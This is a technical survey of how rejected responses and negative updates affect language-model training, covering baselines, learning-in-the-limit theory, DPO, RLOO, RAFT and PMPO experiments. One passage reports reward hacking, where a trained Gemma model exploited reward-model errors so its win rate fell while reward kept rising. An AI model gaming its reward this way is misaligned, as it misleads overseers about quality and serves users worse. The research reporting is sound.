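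*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this kind of self-reinforcement "committal" behaviour. It finds that baselines whose gradients have equal variance still produce different learning curves. Low baselines lead to committal behaviour, while high ones make the learner "second-guess itself". For a variant called natural policy gradient, the paper proves that the baseline with the least variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while some larger baselines guarantee the optimal one. These results concern small decision problems, but they suggest that negative updates can do more than reduce noise, even on-policy.

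Offline data breaks the proof outright. The sum above is zero only if the model being trained wrote the samples. Reusing a batch has the same effect, since after one step the samples come from a slightly older model. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, worked out what the baseline does then. Write $\mu$ for the distribution that produced the samples, $\mu^+$ for its correct answers and $p_\mu$ for its pass rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the loss is

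$$\text{constant}+p_\mu\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu^+\|\pi_\theta)-b\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$$

The middle term is SFT on the successes. The last term pushes the model away from everything in the data, including the good answers, and has no lower limit.

Suppose that half the examples in a fixed dataset for the two-answer problem are correct. With no baseline, the expected push on the correct answer's logit is half the model's probability of answering wrongly, so it shrinks as the model improves. With a baseline of 0.5, the push stays at 0.25 even when the model is right 99.9% of the time. On-policy training would avoid this constant push, because a model that accurate would rarely sample the wrong answer. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B offline on school maths problems, REINFORCE with unmodified negative updates badly damaged its accuracy.

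Dropping the failures makes the loss bounded and the training stable. But according to Le Roux and colleagues, it also keeps the model closer to the source of the samples, so developers have to generate new ones sooner. Song and colleagues similarly note that when their positive-only loss is used on samples from another model, it fits that model's successes, which isn't the same as following the current model's own gradient.

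#### When a baseline is part of the right answer

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that only two designs in a broad family of updates leave the optimal model unchanged when another model wrote the samples. This condition matters because an update that moves a model away from the optimum can't be trusted to find it.

One method reweights each response by the ratio of its probability under the optimal model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so its variance typically grows exponentially with length. The other method keeps a KL penalty and subtracts a particular baseline; the group average can serve as this baseline. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, reward minus penalty is the same for every response, so subtracting the average gives every response a weight of zero and the model does not change.

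Negative updates are part of what makes the KL design correct, but the reweighting design can use only positive ones. If the reference model generated the samples, SFT with weights of $e^{s/\beta}$ weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model, up to a constant. Positive updates alone can therefore reach the same optimum in theory, though this method is noisy.

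Cao and colleagues also show that shifting the baseline by a constant can make training pessimistic, meaning that it avoids responses the data barely cover. Their guarantee then no longer needs data that cover every model under consideration. In Le Roux and colleagues' formula, a lower baseline pulls the model towards its data, so the shift should be downward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for a group with pass rate $p$ and shift $\delta$, leaving out any KL penalty: $1-p-\delta$ for successes and $-(p+\delta)$ for failures. Setting $\delta=-p$ gives weights of 1 and 0, which is positive-only training. Ignoring failures can therefore be seen as a cautious choice that makes most sense when the data are old or sparse.

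### What positive examples can't rule out

Policy gradient theory takes the reward as given. In an older theory, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, a learner sees only correct examples and has to work out the rule behind them. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) traces his motivation to the now-disputed claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone.

In Gold's setting, a language is any set of strings, such as all the acceptable answers to some question. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, including the true one. An adversary shows the learner strings from the true language, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually show every string. After each string the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

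Suppose the learner wants to know how many minutes a stained shirt can safely soak. Either the maximum is some whole number $i$, or there is no maximum. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) uses an abstract version of these possibilities, a collection containing the set of all whole numbers and every set $\{1,\dots,i\}$.

No learner succeeds on this problem. The adversary shows the number 1 until the learner guesses a maximum of 1, which it must do eventually because that may be the correct answer. The adversary then shows 1 and 2 until the learner guesses 2, and so on. The learner keeps changing its guess forever, but the sequence contains every whole number, so the correct answer is that there is no maximum. Starting with the guess "no maximum" doesn't help, because no safe soaking time can contradict it. A single unsafe time would rule that guess out. For example, if 600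 minutes ruins the shirt, only finitely many maximums remain, and the learner can guess the longest safe time seen so far.

Identification from positive examples fails for any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, according to Gold's theorem as stated in *Why Code, Why Now* (2026). If every string is labeled as belonging to the language or not, identification works for every countable collection. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that theorem alongside the condition that Dana Angluin found in 1980 for learning from positive examples alone. Angluin's condition is that each language must have a finite set of its own strings that no strictly smaller candidate contains. "No maximum" has no such set, because any finite list of times fits under some maximum.

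An overgeneral candidate doesn't always prevent learning from positive examples alone. If the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the learner can guess "strings of even length" until an odd-length string appears, then switch to "all strings".

### Valid answers without the full range

A chatbot has to write good answers, but it doesn't have to identify the rule behind them. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's adversary but asked the learner to produce new strings from the true language. They proved that one algorithm eventually produces only valid new strings, for every countable collection of infinite languages. The algorithm receives no negative examples and no feedback on whether its outputs are correct.

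*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm, which builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and writes from a candidate far down the chain. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every candidate after it is a subset, so the output belongs to the true language. In the even-length example, the learner writes only even-length strings until it sees an odd-length one, which rules that candidate out. With infinitely many candidates, however, there may always be a smaller one that fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the algorithm may then keep moving to smaller candidates and write from an ever smaller part of the true language.

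Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss is often unavoidable. They define breadth as being able to produce every unseen string in the language. If a collection isn't identifiable from positive examples, no generator in a large class, which includes everything that writes one token at a time, can achieve both validity and breadth. This holds even when the examples are random samples rather than chosen by an adversary. The proof is by contradiction. If a generator's outputs matched the true language exactly, a learner could compare them with the candidates and identify the language, which was assumed to be impossible. When negative examples are also available, a generator can achieve both for every countable collection.

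A better network wouldn't fix this, because the problem is missing information. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) likewise calls such impossibility results architecture-independent. But the loss can be partial. Kalavasis and colleagues cite later work in which a generator stops making errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. For laundry advice, a narrow range of good answers may be enough.

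### Detecting errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. A detector receives true statements one by one and can check whether a given model can produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on an answer to whether everything the model can produce is true.

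They prove that a detector with only true statements exists exactly when the collection is identifiable. To turn a detector into an identifier, give it each candidate language as if that were the model's output. The true statements eventually eliminate candidates that leave something out, and the detector eliminates candidates that contain something false. (Their own example of an impossible collection, the multiples of each whole number, is in fact identifiable, since the learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. This doesn't affect the theorem.)

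Hallucination detection is possible for every countable collection when the detector receives labelled false statements. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it receives a statement labelled false that the model can produce. The theorem assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label. Until then, the model may still be able to produce false statements that the detector has not yet received.

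### How far the theorems reach

Karbasi and colleagues read their result as support for RLHF, and Kalavasis and colleagues say much the same about theirs. The theorems support the narrower claim that a learner may need information about errors, not that this information must enter through a negative update. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, uses a checker's verdicts on wrong answers without any negative update. The theorems therefore give a reason to collect bad responses, but little reason to keep them after use.

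Preference data are also a poor match for Gold's labels because they only rank responses. Li and colleagues studied pairs in which exactly one string belongs to the language but the learner isn't told which. With clean data, a learner can identify strictly fewer collections of languages from such pairs than from positive examples alone. Much of a pair's value therefore comes from knowing which response was preferred.

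The results hold only in the limit. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let the learner ask whether particular strings belong to the true language. A finite number of answers doesn't expand the range of language collections for which the learner can eventually generate valid strings, but an unlimited number does. Real training sets are finite, so how fast negatives help is what matters in practice, and these theorems don't measure it.

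Validity and breadth also don't depend on how likely an output is. A language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so by these definitions it has full breadth and always hallucinates. The theorems don't distinguish between dryer advice that appears in one of a trillion answers and dryer advice that appears in half of them. They apply more naturally to a model whose developers cut off unlikely outputs.

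Finally, a pretrained model starts from a different position than the learner in Gold's setting. Gold's strings have no meaning, so one string can't convey that another is wrong. Pretraining text includes sentences like "never put a wine stain in the dryer", which are positive examples of text but also warn against a bad answer. A pretrained model may therefore have learned a great deal about errors before anyone collects a rejected response.

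### What pairs identify

A different theory fits preference data more closely. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as learning a distribution. It supposes that there is a target model $\pi^*$, the one developers would like to have, and that judges prefer responses in line with its probabilities:

$$\text{odds that judges prefer } a \text{ to } b=\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

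Here $\gamma$ sets how sharply preferences follow the target. If judges prefer $a$ to $b$ 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. With $\gamma=1$, the target makes $a$ three times as likely as $b$, and with $\gamma=0.5$, nine times. With enough pairs, the developers can work out the ratios between all responses, and these determine the target because probabilities sum to one. But they have to choose $\gamma$ themselves, because it can't be inferred from the comparisons.

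Chosen responses alone don't determine the target, because their frequencies mix quality with how often each response was sampled. Suppose there are only two answers, A and C, and each makes up half of the chosen responses. This could happen because the sampling model writes both equally often and judges are indifferent, or because it writes A only a third of the time and judges prefer A in seven out of eight direct comparisons. With $\gamma=1$, the target probability of A is 50% in the first case and 87.5% in the second, but SFT on the chosen responses trains the model toward 50% in both. The pairs distinguish the two cases because they show how often A beat C.

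*Beyond RLHF* proves that, for a loss that resembles DPO without the reference model, the divergence between the target and the trained model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the target is among a finite set of models under consideration, that differences in score are bounded, and that the sampled responses cover what the target would write. The last assumption matters because if the sampled responses to a question about removing a stain recommend only bleach or the dryer, comparing them doesn't show how good blotting is.

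The preference assumption is also strong. If judges prefer a full explanation to a bare "yes", each acceptable wording of the explanation must be more likely than "yes", even though any exact wording of a long answer is normally very improbable. DPO avoids this by measuring probabilities relative to the reference model. Its pairs then determine how much probability each response should gain or lose compared with the others.

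Rejected responses aren't the only way to fill the gap, though. Chosen responses don't show what they were compared with, but developers have that information if their own model wrote both responses in every pair. SFT on the chosen responses then multiplies each response's probability by twice its win rate, so dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the original's recovers the win rates. Under Bradley–Terry, these determine the scores up to a constant. With unlimited data, chosen responses and the original model are therefore enough to find the target. But the calculation requires a nearly perfect fit to long responses that mostly appear only once, whereas a pair gives the comparison directly.

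## What happens when both approaches use the same preference data?

In theory, unlimited chosen responses from a known model could make negative examples unnecessary. But real datasets are finite, so the practical question is which kind of training produces a better model from the same data.

In an early comparison in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH. One baseline, Preferred-FT, was SFT on the chosen response from each pair. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO improved on those responses.

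The design favoured DPO in two ways. The DPO run started from the Preferred-FT model, so it had all of the baseline's training plus another stage. The models were also compared against the chosen responses, which a perfect imitator would beat only half the time, so Preferred-FT could hardly do better than that even if it worked as intended.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of rejected responses could make a model degenerate into meaningless text. This could happen when they raised the probability of chosen responses at the same time but left out DPO's weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the two responses correctly.

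### The same pairs with and without the rejected half

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on chosen responses more fairly, starting both from the same model and using the same pairs. In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each prompt from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, and a reward model picked the better one. In the other, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where the responses came from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On both datasets, DPO improved the average score from a reward model much more than SFT did.

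The AlpacaFarm result follows partly from how the pairs were made. The model wrote both responses in each pair, so SFT on the chosen ones could at most double any response's probability, while DPO has no such limit. The UltraFeedback result is more informative because the limit doesn't apply when other models write the responses. But a reward model did the scoring in both cases, and DPO can amplify any biases in such a model's scores.

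To find out when the rejected responses matter, researchers built three artificial tasks in which only the length of the answer counted.

| Best answer | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Pairs of typical length | DPO much better than SFT |
| Close to the average, 203 tokens | Pairs of typical length | About equal |
| As short as possible | 95% of responses cut short | DPO much better than SFT |

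Negative updates helped when the starting model seldom wrote the best answers. When the model already wrote such answers often, SFT on the chosen responses did just as well. Tajwar and colleagues point to a consistent result from the same year by Sharma and colleagues, who found that contrastive training and SFT performed similarly when one AI model supplied both the responses and the preferences.

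The cleanest test used a toy problem without natural language, in which each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and a known formula set the reward. Tajwar and colleagues compared plain SFT on the best of several fixed responses with the same loss plus a term that lowered the probability of the worse responses. Adding the term substantially improved the result and closed the gap with IPO, a contrastive loss related to DPO. Because the positive part of the loss stayed the same, the improvement must come from the negative updates.

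The exception was a simpler version with one-token responses, where SFT on the best response beat IPO when the starting model already favoured good answers. With so few possible responses, raising the probability of the good ones was apparently enough.

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the likelihood of both responses in each pair. SFT on the chosen response made the rejected one more likely too, probably because both were fluent answers to the same prompt. By the end of training, the gap between their log-probabilities had shrunk to around zero. DPO widened the gap on both datasets. With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, both responses became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the greater contrast between responses in UltraFeedback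 pairs.

### Covering every good answer or settling on a few

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results with two measures of how far a model $p$ is from a target distribution $q$. The forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\|p)$, averages over responses from the target, so it is large when the model gives very low probability to responses that are likely under the target. Methods that minimise it are mode-covering, which means they push the model to give some probability to every good answer. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)$, averages over the model's own responses, so it is large when the model produces responses that are very unlikely under the target. Methods that minimise it are mode-seeking, and can reduce it early in training by concentrating probability on a few good answers.

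Weighted SFT on fixed data minimises the forward divergence. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimises the reverse one, up to a regularisation term. If every response has its own logit, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: }\;\eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\qquad\quad\text{reverse: }\;\eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)\right]$$

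In the wine example, suppose the target treats blotting (A) and white wine (D) as equally good, and wants little of the dryer (B) or bleach (C). One step of size one then gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Target | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| After a mode-covering step | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| After a mode-seeking step | 0.154 | 0.062 | 0.325 | 0.459 |

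The mode-seeking step takes more probability away from the bleach advice and leaves 61% on good answers, against 53% for the mode-covering step. But most of the gain goes to D, which was already the more common of the two good answers. In this simple setting, both kinds of training eventually reach the same target, so the advantage of mode-seeking training is speed, which matters because developers usually stop long before the loss reaches its minimum.

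For offline contrastive losses such as DPO, the theory is weaker. Tajwar and colleagues prove that for any model there is some dataset on which a negative update widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as much as a positive update alone, but this may not hold for ordinary preference data. Their proof that the chosen response also becomes more likely assumes that the gradients of the two responses have an inner product of zero or less on average. That assumption looks doubtful for UltraFeedback, where Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product in most test pairs.

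In Tajwar and colleagues' theoretical analysis, weighted SFT, a positive-only method, also becomes mode-seeking when the model keeps generating fresh samples. Either fresh samples or negative updates should therefore speed up learning.

Experiments suggest that combining fresh samples with negative examples works better than using either alone. In these experiments, online DPO sampled new responses from the current model, ranked them with a reward model, and applied the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. On the two tasks that rewarded short answers, it learned faster and ended with better results than offline DPO, PPO or positive-only training on fresh samples. On the task that rewarded answers of average length, all the methods performed similarly.

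### Fresh samples with and without the losers

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared two methods that generate the same number of fresh samples. One is RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of $k$ samples. The other is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which trains on all $k$. In RLOO, the weight on each sample is its reward minus the average reward of the other samples:

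$$w_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

With two samples, RLOO is contrastive. If the rewards are 3 and 1, the weights are 2 and −2, so the update pushes up the probability of the higher-reward sample and pushes down the probability of the other. RAFT gives the higher-reward sample a weight of 1 and ignores the other.

The experiments used the Anthropic-HH dataset and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. For each combination of model and dataset, both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each method's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference summaries or chosen responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won. It also includes DPO, an offline method that uses the fixed pairs.

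| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO won all six comparisons with RAFT, but the size of its lead is uncertain. With 1,000 prompts, chance produces differences of about two points between equally good models, which is more than RLOO's lead in two of the six. The largest lead, 9.9 points, also looks inflated. RLOO scored higher with two samples than with four in that comparison, which suggests that separate training runs vary by several points.

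The average lead shrank from 5.3 points with two samples to 2.4 with four. This fits the best-of-$n$ formulas, since the best of four samples is a stronger positive example than the best of two.

RAFT ignores the loser, but it also differs from RLOO in other ways. RLOO uses the size of the reward gap. If the two rewards are 3.0 and 2.9, RLOO's weights are 0.1 and −0.1, while RAFT still trains on the winner at full weight. RLOO also trains on every sample, so its loss includes more text at each step. A version of RAFT that scaled the winner's update by the reward gap would help separate these effects, but Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test one.

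RAFT with four samples beat DPO in all three settings, although it made no negative updates. Fresh samples and an explicit reward model helped more here than the rejected responses in a fixed dataset. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of negative examples, because RAFT's reward model had also learned from rejected responses.

Answer length could have affected the judge's verdicts on DPO. On Anthropic-HH with Llama, DPO's answers averaged 104 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 62 for RAFT with four samples. Because RLOO's and RAFT's answers were about equally long, length is unlikely to explain the difference between those two methods.

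#### What happens when the rewards are wrong

Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward model's scores. A little noise reduced the two methods' rewards by similar amounts, but more noise reduced RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's.

RLOO's weights are sums and differences of rewards, so noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the response cancels out over many samples. The noise doesn't cancel in the same way when it affects which response is picked as the winner. With enough noise, the winner is random, and SFT on random samples of the model's own output has no effect on average. RLOO's negative weights protect it from noise because they cancel the positive ones when the scores carry no information.

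RAFT was also more sensitive to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because this penalty affects its choice of winner. When Ahmadian and colleagues increased the penalty, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model.

### Separate weights for good and bad responses

DPO and RLOO tie the positive and negative updates together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built a method called PMPO that has a separate weight for each. It needs only a set of accepted responses and a set of rejected ones, which don't have to come in pairs. Training maximises

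$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives SFT on accepted responses. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives training on rejected responses alone.

The last term keeps the trained model close to the reference model. It uses the opposite direction of divergence from the one usual in RLHF, so it is large when the trained model assigns low probability to text that the reference model would write.

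#### Where the tie comes from

The tie follows from rewriting the positive objective in terms of failures. Let $f(y)$ be the probability that a judge rejects response $y$, so that $1-f(y)$ is the probability of acceptance. SFT on accepted samples from the reference model then maximises, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1-f(y)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

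The first sum on the right equals $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so maximising it keeps the model close to the reference. Maximising the second sum lowers the probability of rejected responses. Dividing everything by $F$, the share of the reference model's responses that the judge rejects, gives the negative-only objective with $\beta=1/F$.

Training on rejected responses alone therefore leads to the same model as training on accepted responses alone, given unlimited samples and this exact value of $\beta$. The objective is the same in both cases, but the choice between them affects how well a finite sample estimates it, as with baselines in reinforcement learning.

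The wine example shows what happens when the tie has the wrong strength. Suppose the judge always rejects the dryer (B) and bleach (C), and always accepts blotting (A) and white wine (D). Then $F=0.65$, and the exact value of $\beta$ is about 1.54. If each answer has its own logit, training on rejected responses alone ends here:

| Tie, $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
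| 3.08 | 0.148 | 0.037 | 0.444 | 0.370 |
| 1.54 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 1.2 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a tie strength of 1.54, training removes the two bad answers and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. A stronger tie leaves much of the bad advice in place. A weaker tie produces the squeezing effect again, in which training keeps pushing down answers that are already gone and the freed probability goes to the most common remaining answer. At 1.0, the blotting advice has disappeared, even though no judge rejected it.

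Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single $\beta$ for all prompts, so the tie to the reference model will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. In their language experiments, the judge rejected half of all samples, so $1/F$ is 2, the same value they chose for $\beta$ when training on rejected responses alone.

#### Positives, negatives and both

The language experiments trained Gemma 2B on about 500,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. PMPO accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two.

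Training on positive responses, negative responses, or both improved the reward. Training on both led to faster learning than training on either alone, and was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst of the four responses. Negative-only training needed a large enough $\beta$ to stay stable, while positive-only training was stable at every value tested, including zero.

Faster learning had a drawback. When GPT-4 compared the trained model with the original Gemma on new prompts, the trained model won, but its win rate dropped later in training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. The version trained on both kinds of response started reward hacking soonest. If reward were the only measure, some of this hacking would look like progress.

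The combined version also trained on all four responses, while each of the others trained on two. Some of its speed could come from the extra text, as with RLOO.

The difference was much larger in a robotics experiment in which a simulated arm had to stack coloured blocks. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts of mixed quality and labelled actions in the first 40,000 as better or worse than average. They combined three losses: one for imitating all the recordings, one for imitating the better actions, and one for avoiding the worse ones.

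| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 24 |
| Imitate accepted actions | 27 |
| Imitate everything and accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitate everything, avoid rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The accepted actions were too few to learn the task from, and the full set of recordings taught bad habits along with good ones. The model could learn from the rejected actions which parts of the recordings to ignore. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the dataset to make this effect strong, and that it may be weaker in natural settings. A chatbot that has already been through SFT also has a much better starting point than a model that imitates recordings of mixed quality. Still, the result indicates that negatives should be valuable when good examples are scarce and the model has already learned from many bad ones.

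### Taking DPO apart during training

Each half of the DPO loss may also become more or less useful over a training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, looked for such changes with a technique that a 2026 revision calls endpoint probing. They trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to held-out prompts. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and checked whether a small step on each half of the loss would make those final answers more likely. The score is the inner product of the gradient from that half of the loss and the gradient from SFT on the final answers. A positive score means that the step moves the model towards where it ended up.

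A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and probed with prompts from Anthropic-HH. Early in training, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers, while the negative half moved it away from them. From about step 3,500, the negative half also moved it towards those answers. After about step 5,500, the positive half moved it away from them.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to overfit the chosen responses. To test this, they repeated the probe with prompts from the training data, where overfitting shouldn't disadvantage the positive half, and the reversal disappeared. This supports their explanation, although the two sets of prompts also differ in style and subject.

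A final answer isn't necessarily a good one, so either half of the loss can score negatively without being harmful. To test whether the halves were harmful, Wang and colleagues removed each one during the period when it seemed to be working against the final answers. One run had no negative updates for the first 3,000 steps, and another continued from step 6,000 without positive updates. A judge model compared their answers with the SFT model's on AlpacaEval prompts, and both removals led to lower win rates or unstable training. Each half seems to limit the other's effects, even when it looks unhelpful on the probe.

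They also tried shifting gradually from one half to the other. Their variant, controlled DPO, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[(1-\lambda)\log\rho(y_w)-\lambda\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training. It therefore starts as positive-only training and would end as negative-only training. These are the win rates against the SFT model, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

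| Model | DPO | Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 69.5 |

The effect of negatives is clearer from the course of these runs than from the final scores. Positive updates alone gave only a limited improvement over the SFT model. Win rates rose further as negative updates were added, then usually fell as they completely replaced the positive ones. The best models came from the middle of the runs, when both kinds of update were active.

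This result seems to conflict with the removal experiment, where leaving out negative updates at the start lowered win rates. Controlled DPO often leaves them out at the start too, yet it can end up outperforming DPO. Both results could hold if early negative updates are useful but later ones can make up for their absence.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the small spread between runs suggests. Wang and colleagues chose the best settings for each method, and controlled DPO has two extra settings, the steps at which the shift begins and ends. They also reported win rates without correcting for length. DPO can make answers longer, as Ferrara and colleagues found, and a judge biased toward long answers would score them higher.

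Weakening negative updates also had mixed effects in PPO. Reducing their weight by a few per cent at regular intervals raised Pythia's win rate from 56.0% to 56.9%. With reductions of up to half, the model appeared to overfit to responses that happened to score well.

### What each approach costs

SFT on the chosen half of a preference dataset doesn't reduce labelling, because someone still had to compare the responses. SFT avoids that labelling only if developers get good answers another way, such as by paying experts to write them. RAFT also needs comparisons when its reward model learns from them. Ahmadian and colleagues had 93,000 preference pairs for the summaries and 112,000 for Anthropic-HH.

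The form of the labels can matter as much as their number. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button usually see only one response, so their feedback doesn't form pairs. Developers can use the thumbs-up responses for SFT, or use both thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses with a method like PMPO.

The methods differ more in how much compute they use. A DPO step processes two responses for each prompt, while SFT on the chosen response processes one. When an experiment gives both methods the same number of passes over the data, DPO therefore processes about twice as much text and also has to run the reference model.

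| Method | Responses in the loss, per prompt | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 1, fixed | The model itself |
| DPO | 2, fixed | The model and the reference |
| RAFT | 1 of $k$ fresh samples | The model and a reward model; the reference if there is a penalty |
| RLOO | All $k$ fresh samples | The model, the reference and a reward model |
| PPO | All fresh samples | The model, the reference, a reward model and a critic |

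The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. If all the models are this size, PPO needs 56 gigabytes for weights alone, and RLOO needs 42. Training needs considerably more for gradients and optimizer state. Offline DPO doesn't have to keep the reference model in memory, because developers can compute its probabilities for the fixed pairs once and then unload it. They can't do this in advance for responses that the model being trained hasn't written yet. Some contrastive methods, such as SimPO, don't use a reference model.

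PMPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model has another drawback. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute the divergence at every position from both models' probabilities for every possible next token, whereas DPO needs only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the two responses.

Negative updates can reduce the number of samples needed. RLOO with two samples per prompt did about as well as RAFT with four, or better, in all three settings. This saves time because the model has to generate each sample one token at a time, whereas a training step can process all the tokens of a finished response together.

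Reusing samples also reduces how many must be generated. On the short-answer task, Tajwar and colleagues found that positive-only training on the best samples improved when they took two steps on each batch instead of one, but too many steps kept the model close to its old outputs. PPO could take eight steps on a batch with little loss in performance, because it ignores samples that the current model has moved too far from.

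Neither approach is always easier to tune. In PMPO's simulated control tasks, learning from accepted responses alone worked about equally well with $\beta$ anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning from rejected responses alone required a $\beta$ above 1, and learning from both worked best above 0.5. But $\beta$ doesn't affect which responses PMPO accepts, whereas a badly chosen penalty in RAFT selects the wrong responses for training.

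## Does the rejected response carry information that the chosen one lacks?

A negative update might help just by making some bad text less likely, or the model might learn something from the particular rejected response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve and that the rejected ones often matter little. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), however, show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of weak responses can improve a model even when SFT on the better response of each pair makes it worse. Both ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training.

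### When the chosen responses are good

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They ran DPO on different pairings and SFT on the best responses alone. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is a length-adjusted win rate, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods.

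| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

When the rejected response was always the worst one, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen response was always the best one, replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one added only 2.9 points. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the same two changes added 5.7 and 1.3 points.

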